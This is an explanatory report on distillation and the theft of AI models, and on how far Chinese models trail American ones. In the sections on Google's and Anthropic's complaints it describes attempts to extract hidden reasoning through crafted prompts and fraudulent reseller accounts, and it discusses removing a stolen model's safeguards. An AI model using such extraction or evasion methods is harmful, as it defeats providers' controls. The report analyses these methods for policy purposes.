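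These gaps probably exaggerate what the teacher contributed. A student trained on bare answers learns to answer without working through the problem, which would hurt its score even if it could already solve the problem. The benefit of full solutions also depended on the student. On the harder problems, the smallest Llama model scored only 8.2 per cent when trained on full solutions, compared with 6.5 per cent when trained on answers alone.

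Reasoning must also suit the student. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that a correct solution can still be poor training material if it skips steps, rambles or uses unfamiliar expressions, and proposes refining the student's own attempts instead. Some of what looks like copying is reinforcement of behaviour the student already had. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probability of each sentence in a solution under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student afterwards. Some sentences were about equally probable in all three. The student could already produce others before distillation, which only made them more frequent.

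Because a model's reasoning is so useful to copiers, providers try to withhold it. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary. Copiers respond by asking the model to explain its answer at length. The explanation may differ from the original reasoning but can still be used for training.

A teacher model can also grade answers. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, describe developers using a stronger model to clean existing data, score its quality and rank pairs of answers. The rankings can then supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had earlier used o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, to mark the individual steps of mathematical solutions. A scoring model trained on those marks did better than one trained with an established automatic method. An advantage of grading over imitation is that the student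 can in principle learn to do things the teacher cannot, because the student writes its own answers and the teacher only has to recognise the better one.

Developers increasingly want models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent's transcript records each action and its result, including what the agent did after a failure. Because the actions are text, a student model can train on them with the same loss as on other text. Transcripts of long tasks are especially valuable because reinforcement learning on those tasks is slow and expensive. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a related method in which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming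 problems. They then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

### A worked example from Shanghai

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is an unusually open account of distillation from a closed American model. The Shanghai Jiao Tong group had begun with tree search, but in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, it reported that distilling o1 was simpler and worked well. The group ran two separate experiments.

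One study tested whether o1's way of reasoning would carry over to other subjects. From o1's answers to mathematics problems, the researchers selected about 5,000 in which the model checked and corrected its work. They used GPT-4o mini to translate these into Chinese, and the final set had 10,750 examples in the two languages. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on this set. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was already one of the best open models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that it equalled or beat Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which is more than five times its size, on every measure except following instructions.

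| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions and planning, first set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Open questions and planning, second set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting a false premise in the question | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| General Chinese facts | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety, average of three sets | 94.3 | 93.0 |

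The student learned a way of working but gained no knowledge. It gave fuller and better-organised answers to open questions, although its new training data didn't cover such questions. Its factual accuracy stayed level or fell, partly because longer answers gave it more room to make things up. It sometimes wrote out a web search, though it had no web access, and invented the results. The gains should be treated with some caution because they are based on three experts' marks for 100 questions, and people may favour long, orderly answers whether or not they are better.

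The other experiment was in mathematics and used a different student, Qwen2.5-Math-72B. The researchers first trained it on existing solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in more detail, and then on long solutions distilled from o1. It solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, compared with 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini.

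The student's win over o1-preview, which the paper highlights in its title, was by one problem in 30 and could be luck. *Scaling of Search and Learning* adds that the student's actual teacher was o1-mini, which remained well ahead. Huang and colleagues also give no score for Qwen2.5-Math-72B before distillation, so the result doesn't show how much of the student's final performance came from OpenAI's model.

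Their success made them uneasy, because they believed that many groups were distilling o1 without admitting it and that the habit would leave researchers dependent on whoever built the next teacher. They also argued that a distilled model can never surpass its teacher. That claim is too strong when distillation is combined with other methods, since a developer can keep only the teacher's correct answers or continue with reinforcement learning after the teacher's examples run out. But this further progress requires more compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on the model, calls distillation economical and effective but concludes that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Adding a teacher's data also doesn't always help. Wildeford and Bearman, who want strong measures against distillation, acknowledge that the new data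 can interact unpredictably with a model's earlier training, and that the amount of ability it transfers is in dispute.

### Is distillation legal?

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is not illegal in itself, and companies routinely do it with their own models. Google Cloud and OpenAI sell distillation services. The usual legal obstacle is the provider's terms of use. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. Distillation is unauthorised if it breaks such terms or gets round the provider's limits on access, for instance through accounts opened under false names. Huang and colleagues, with OpenAI's terms in mind, said that their distillation was strictly for research and that they would not disclose all of it.

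Large-scale distillation could also count as theft of trade secrets, but this is unsettled. Wildeford and Bearman want the American government to impose sanctions on that basis, though they concede that this would be a new interpretation of the law. A provider would struggle to argue that its answers are secret when it sells them to anyone. It might have a better case if a customer extracts reasoning that the provider deliberately hides.

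The American and Chinese governments disagree less about distillation itself than about how it is used. In September 2026, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory that called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" but accused China-based companies of using it aggressively on an industrial scale (Kobie, *What is AI distillation?*, 2026). At a meeting in Chengdu that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard development method. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

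### Stealing the weights

A stolen weight file gives the thief the whole model at once. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that the weights are the product of the data, research and compute that went into training. The compute reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. To use the weights, the thief needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of the network. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and an expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

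RAND listed distillation among the ways of stealing weights, but distillation and direct theft give very different results. Distillation produces new weights that imitate the teacher on the kinds of task in the examples, while theft yields the original model with all its abilities, including those the thief would not have thought to ask about. The thief can also train the model further, remove its safeguards and use it without being monitored. The thief can also compute the model's full probabilities and use them to distil a smaller model by Hinton's original method. But the thief still lacks the training data, the code and the people who made the model, so the stolen copy falls behind as the owner releases better models.

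Frontier models take up terabytes, which makes them harder to copy unnoticed. Still, RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with researchers, and a Mistral model leaked in January 2024. These leaks reveal little about espionage. The lack of a known state theft is also weak evidence that none has happened, because government experts told RAND that the great majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

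RAND defined five security levels according to the strongest attack that a system could probably withstand. It described each attack by its approximate scale:

| Level | Attackers | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
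| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND put insiders and criminal gangs on the same level because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, even though insiders have far less money and far more access. The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for competition between the United States and China. The most capable states can mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, so a company that could keep out criminals might still lose its weights to an operation that is routine for an intelligence agency.

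Since 2024, others have begun to turn the definition of the top level, SL5, into a set of requirements. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, and IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

### What the laboratories report

Companies seldom say which of RAND's levels they have reached, though Google DeepMind is a partial exception. DeepMind reported having SL2 security, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an AI Lab Watch review that predates the companies' 2026 policies. The reviewer found that claim credible. OpenAI did not indicate which attackers it could resist, and the reviewer guessed that its security was slightly above SL2. Elon Musk's xAI said that it could prevent theft by a motivated attacker other than a state, which the reviewer found very implausible. AI Lab Watch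 notes elsewhere that DeepMind's framework recommends security as high as SL4 for future systems, once AI does almost all of the research with little human involvement.

Anthropic uses its own scale. Its ASL-3 standard, as summarised in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, aims to prevent attackers other than states from stealing weights. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. But under the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic's security must cover insider threats, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He adds that Anthropic, citing RAND's SL4, recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

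However, a recommendation to the industry is weaker than a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now considers some of its earlier commitments sensible only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. In the statements above, none of these companies says it could keep out a determined state. Outsiders also have few ways to check what the companies do say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

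In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese agents steal the weights of a model called Agent-2 early in 2027. Agent-2 is the best model of OpenBrain, an invented American company whose security is not strong enough to stop a state. The theft brings China's leading developer much closer to the frontier, but OpenBrain has more compute and soon trains a better model. The story assumes that the theft succeeds, so it is not evidence of how likely such a theft is. It illustrates why a stolen model could matter more in future, because if AI systems do much of the work of AI research, a thief could use the model to do research as well as offer it as a product.

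### Secrets that leave with people

A company's know-how is harder to guard than its weights. The techniques and design decisions that make models better or cheaper are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very short. Experts at a RAND workshop observed that the transformer's central idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

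Know-how is less useful to a rival at first than a weight file, since it cannot be run, but it may be more useful in the longer term. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as the capacity to build frontier AI rather than to use one instance of it, because a better training method improves every later model. But only someone with enough compute, data and engineers can apply it. A small criminal group might do a lot of damage with stolen weights and have no use for a training method, while a large Chinese developer could use the method to train its next model.

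The experts were most worried about people, including employees who say too much in conversation or conference talks. The study sets out five levels of protection for know-how, parallel to those for weights. The lower levels are ordinary good practice. The highest could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, which would slow the research the company was trying to protect.

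Engineers who join a competitor may use their general knowledge there, but not their former employer's secrets. Companies hire from one another partly to obtain that general knowledge. Taking confidential files is a crime in the United States, and a more serious one if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. In a case that did not involve China, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project who later worked for Uber, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from Google.

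In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages of confidential material while secretly involved with Chinese technology companies. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, not the weights of a model or the recipe for training one. The trial did not establish that any Chinese model improved as a result of the theft.

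## What Chinese developers have copied or are accused of copying

Most public accusations that Chinese companies copied American models concern distillation, and most come from the American companies that sell those models. The accusers rely on account records that outsiders cannot inspect. Firmer evidence comes from papers in which Chinese researchers describe using American models' answers, but most of these projects were small.

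### OpenAI and Google

The first suspicions date from 2024. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after the release.

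In a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using new, disguised methods to get round its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes other passages, in which OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies relied on networks of unauthorised resellers. OpenAI also wrote that these companies had gone beyond collecting the model's reasoning and now had it generate training data, which they cleaned and used in several further stages of training. The quoted passages do not include the number of accounts or requests, so they give little indication of scale.

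Google published its own complaint the same day. It had identified more than 100,000 prompts designed to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google believed the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) reports that Google blamed "commercially motivated" actors. In its description of the campaign, Google does not name a company or country, although Computer Weekly and others have presented it alongside the accusations against China.

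### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is roughly one request and the model's answer.

In a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Freifeld's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described new campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

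The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company in each disclosure. All the figures are minimums.

| Company | February | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | No count given |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
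| Z.ai | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | – | – | No count given |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, but even if the later one includes all 28.8 million exchanges from the June letter, at least 122 million are new. Either Alibaba's use of Claude grew after 5 June, or Anthropic later recognised more of the earlier traffic as Alibaba's.

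In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, gave a lower total of 44.8 million exchanges by four companies. The company figures in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* add up to 45.35 million. The difference appears to come from rounding. Anthropic's February figures for the three companies add up to 16.55 million, which it described as "over 16 million", and adding 16 million to the 28.8 million in the June letter gives 44.8 million. SCSP used only those two disclosures. Adding the September figures to February's, and leaving out the June letter to avoid counting Alibaba twice, gives at least 206 million.

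These totals do not measure how many training examples the companies obtained. An agent working on one programming task may need dozens of exchanges, and some exchanges served other purposes. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for research on model design, and that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. But a small number of good examples can be enough. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 started from only about 5,000 answers, so even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February could have produced a useful training set.

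The companies seem to have wanted different things from Claude. According to Anthropic's February post, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer away from censored subjects. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

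The September report also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers believing they came from Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One user, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot deceived its customers and sent sensitive Chinese data to an American company. The accusation also makes the request counts harder to interpret as a measure of copying, because some relayed answers may not have been used for training.

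Anthropic's commercial interest in these claims goes beyond its competition with the companies it accuses. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it asked for government help against Alibaba, a combination that Osmonbekov (2026) examines in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. In February it also argued that distillation strengthened the case for export controls, which it already supported. But a company about to sell shares also has some reason not to advertise that rivals can copy its product.

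### Resellers and attribution

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so people there often use resellers known as transfer stations. A transfer station opens many accounts, often with false identities or stolen payment cards, and forwards its customers' requests through them. Anthropic can see the reseller's accounts but not its customers. One network described in the February post ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it.

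Anthropic combines several clues to work out who is behind a group of accounts. Accounts that share internet addresses or payment methods, or send requests in a coordinated pattern, probably belong together. The content of the requests can suggest a purpose, for example when hundreds of accounts send slight variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times. Metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request, sometimes points to individuals. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published product plans. In some cases, other American companies had seen the same actors on their own systems.

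These clues are better evidence that a company was involved than of how much traffic it was responsible for. Anthropic found that some accounts in the pools it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If it attributed every request in those pools to Alibaba, its figure is too high, but its report does not explain how it divided them. SCSP, which generally accepts the accusations, calls the counts "provider-reported allegations" that nobody has independently verified, and warns that using a transfer station does not prove that a customer is distilling. Many customers may simply want help with their work.

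Resellers can also make the counts too low. If a programmer pays a transfer station for help with code, the station can keep a copy of the conversation and sell it to an AI company. Anthropic would see only ordinary programming questions, and the AI company would get training data without querying Claude itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of this kind. It also accuses MiniMax of using a shell company to secretly run a transfer station that offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's own. This may be why Anthropic gave no counts for either company in September.

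### The American government's accusations

The US government made its first general accusation on 23 April 2026, in a White House memo blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China", reported by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Soon afterwards, a State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In July, the administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3.

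The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer no independent estimate of the cost.

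The advisory lists the American models that several of the companies allegedly used, and some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published R1 and the first version of V3 by January 2025, so those two American models could have contributed only to later versions, and only after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

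The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's report, published the same week, does not confirm this. It says that Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The only attempt to copy Fable that it describes is by Z.ai, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish.

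The advisory is only partly independent of the companies' own claims. For example, it repeats Anthropic's February report that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But it also accuses StepFun, which is not among the seven companies Anthropic named, and covers the use of models from Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it, and SecureWorld points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction.

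### What Chinese documents show

Reuters has twice searched Chinese documents for evidence of distillation. The first review, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covered more than 80 papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. In one paper, researchers in a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could do the work inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media.

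The papers show that institutions linked to the Chinese military have trained models on the outputs of American models. However, the American models they used, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, were not frontier models in 2025, and the systems trained on their outputs had narrow tasks. Other papers in the review describe distillation with no stated connection to an American model. In one from 2024, a military university shrank an image-processing model to run on drones.

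The second review, which AsiaOne published in November, covered more than 300 documents, including company disclosures, job advertisements and government papers. The documents show distillation spreading from academic experiments into industry, where companies sell software to automate it and specialist workers prepare the training material. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. After refining and scoring the answers, they trained smaller Qwen models on them. Of the documents reviewed, this paper comes closest to an admission by one of the accused developers, because it confirms that Alibaba staff trained Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs. It is not evidence for the much larger campaign against Claude that Anthropic alleges.

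DeepSeek acknowledges using synthetic data, meaning text written by models, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds that it has not fully explained where it got the data it used to train R1 from V3. Developers can generate synthetic data with their own models, so DeepSeek's acknowledgement does not show whether it used OpenAI's.

The government documents in the November review encourage distillation in general. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industry. For example, a manufacturer could distil a large Qwen model into a small one that runs on a factory computer. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models.

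### The replies from China

Moonshot has denied the accusation about Kimi K3 and says the model came from its own innovations. None of the six companies named in September responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company may prefer not to discuss its training data even if the accusation is false.

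Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in broad terms. PC Gamer reports that the embassy in Washington called the White House's April claim "pure slander". In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China has also accused the United States of pursuing AI "hegemonism".

The tone was more practical in private. According to an American official, the Chinese side said at the Chengdu talks in July that it was open to acting against theft, in reply to a US Commerce Department warning that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. China's internet regulator did not comment on this account. The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two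 people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

Beijing's other reply is that American companies have done much the same thing. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books. According to Computer Weekly, music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over songs, and OpenAI faces a group of copyright cases in New York. Ars Technica likewise called it a "somewhat loaded position" for Google to describe the copying of Gemini as intellectual property theft.

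American companies' use of pirated books has no bearing on whether Alibaba used Claude, but it does weaken their claim to a moral advantage. These companies could reply that a distilled model competes directly with the model it learned from. Anthropic relied on a similar distinction in 2023, when it told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works was fair partly because it did not prevent the sale of the originals. Many authors would answer that AI-written text competes with their work too. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, but had received no response by publication.

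## How far Chinese models are behind

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models from a few weeks to nine months behind American ones. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it comes from people using "the gap" to mean different measurements.

### Four measures

The difference in score is the number of points by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one on a test. The backward lag is the time since American models first reached the level that Chinese models have now, and anyone with dated test scores can calculate it. The forward lag is the time Chinese models will need to reach the present American level, which requires a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out that people who talk about the gap usually mean the backward lag. The last measure is the lag behind models that American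 companies have built but not released.

If American models gain *a* points per month, Chinese models gain *c*, and Chinese models are *g* points behind, then the backward lag (the time since American models had the current Chinese score) is *g/a* months. The forward lag (the time Chinese models need to reach the current American score) is *g/c* months. The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. Real scores jump with each release, so estimates also depend on whether the analyst compares individual models or fits a trend line through them.

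Epoch AI's scores and scaling01's calculations give these figures for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026:

| Measure | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Difference in score | About 5 points on Epoch AI's index |
| Backward lag | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Forward lag | 5 to 8 months more to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| Lag behind unreleased models | Unknown, but longer |

### Putting many tests on one scale

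A single test is useful only for a year or two, because models soon answer nearly everything on it correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

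p = σ(s · (θ − δ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ the benchmark's difficulty and *s* how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Software finds the values that best fit all the known results, so two models can be compared even if they have not taken all the same tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

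The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, uses a simpler version without *s* and gives equal weight to five subject areas. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

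### From points to months

According to SCSP, the best American score on the ECI rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That is 21 points in 17 months, or about 1.2 points a month. Kimi K3 scored 158, which is 5 points lower, or roughly four months behind at the American rate of progress.

The lag is slightly longer if counted from Kimi K3's release. At 1.2 points a month, American models reached 158 in early February, a little over five months before Kimi K3 came out. The release dates of individual models are consistent with this. Epoch AI puts Kimi K3 at 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), released on 5 March. But Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, equivalent to about two months of progress either way.

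### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

In September 2023, the best Chinese model was 26 points behind, according to SCSP's approximate figures. When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the gap was about 3 points. R1 scored 139.7, between OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) and the full o1 (December 2024) in Epoch AI's table. Measured back to those models' releases, R1 was between one and four months behind. In *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that DeepSeek was really about eight months behind at the time but had matched a few important abilities sooner.

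DeepSeek's R1 came close to the leading American models while reinforcement learning was still cheap, but American companies then spent far more on it. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and an updated R1 scored 142.0 in May. That November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. By late April 2026 the gap had grown to almost 11 points, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Kimi K2.6 at 151.0.

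The gap halved over the next three months. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max reached 153.6 in May, and Kimi K3 followed in July. Kimi K3 has nearly twice as many weights as DeepSeek V4, and Mowshowitz attributes many of its gains to size. Distillation probably contributed too, though nobody has established how much.

Part of this rise and fall comes from the timing of releases. Mowshowitz observes that China looks one day further behind each day without a new Chinese model, then seems to catch up all at once when one comes out. Kimi K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so it was not evidence that Chinese progress had sped up.

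A steadier picture comes from asking how long each American record stood before a Chinese model equalled it. Epoch AI's scores and release dates give the following times:

| American model | Score | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | 147.1 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
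| o3-pro | 147.5 | Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

The average lag in the table is just under seven months, close to Epoch AI's average of seven for the years since 2023, when lags ranged from four months to 14. The lags may be getting shorter, but small errors in the scores could account for the apparent trend. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 fell 0.6 points short of o3's score in December 2025, and counting it as a match would cut the lag for o3 from 9.4 months to 7.5. The table also leaves out records that Chinese models had not yet matched. No Chinese model had equalled GPT-5.4 Pro by the start of August 2026, five months after its release.

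The lag in months changed much less than the gap in score. The American frontier rose by almost 9 points between November 2025 and April 2026, much faster than usual, so Chinese developers could stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in points.

### Why the estimates differ

Kimi K3 prompted the most optimistic claims for China. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) makes such a claim in its title, but adds that newer American models might restore some of the lead. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lags by six to eight months.

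These claims rest largely on two rankings. Kimi K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631 in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building web pages), according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means people would prefer Kimi K3's page about 57 per cent of the time. Kimi K3 also came third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 finds a backward lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, but agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the index.

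Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, reports the performance gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. The gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the year to mid-2026 and fell to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was down to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

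Percentages like these cannot be converted into months. On a test where every good model scores above 95 per cent, even a large difference in ability shows up as a point or two. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. In March 2026, Stanford's AI Index found the best American model ahead by only 2.7 per cent and described the gap as "effectively closed". At the end of that month, the best Chinese model was 9 points behind on the ECI, at a level American models had passed almost eight months earlier.

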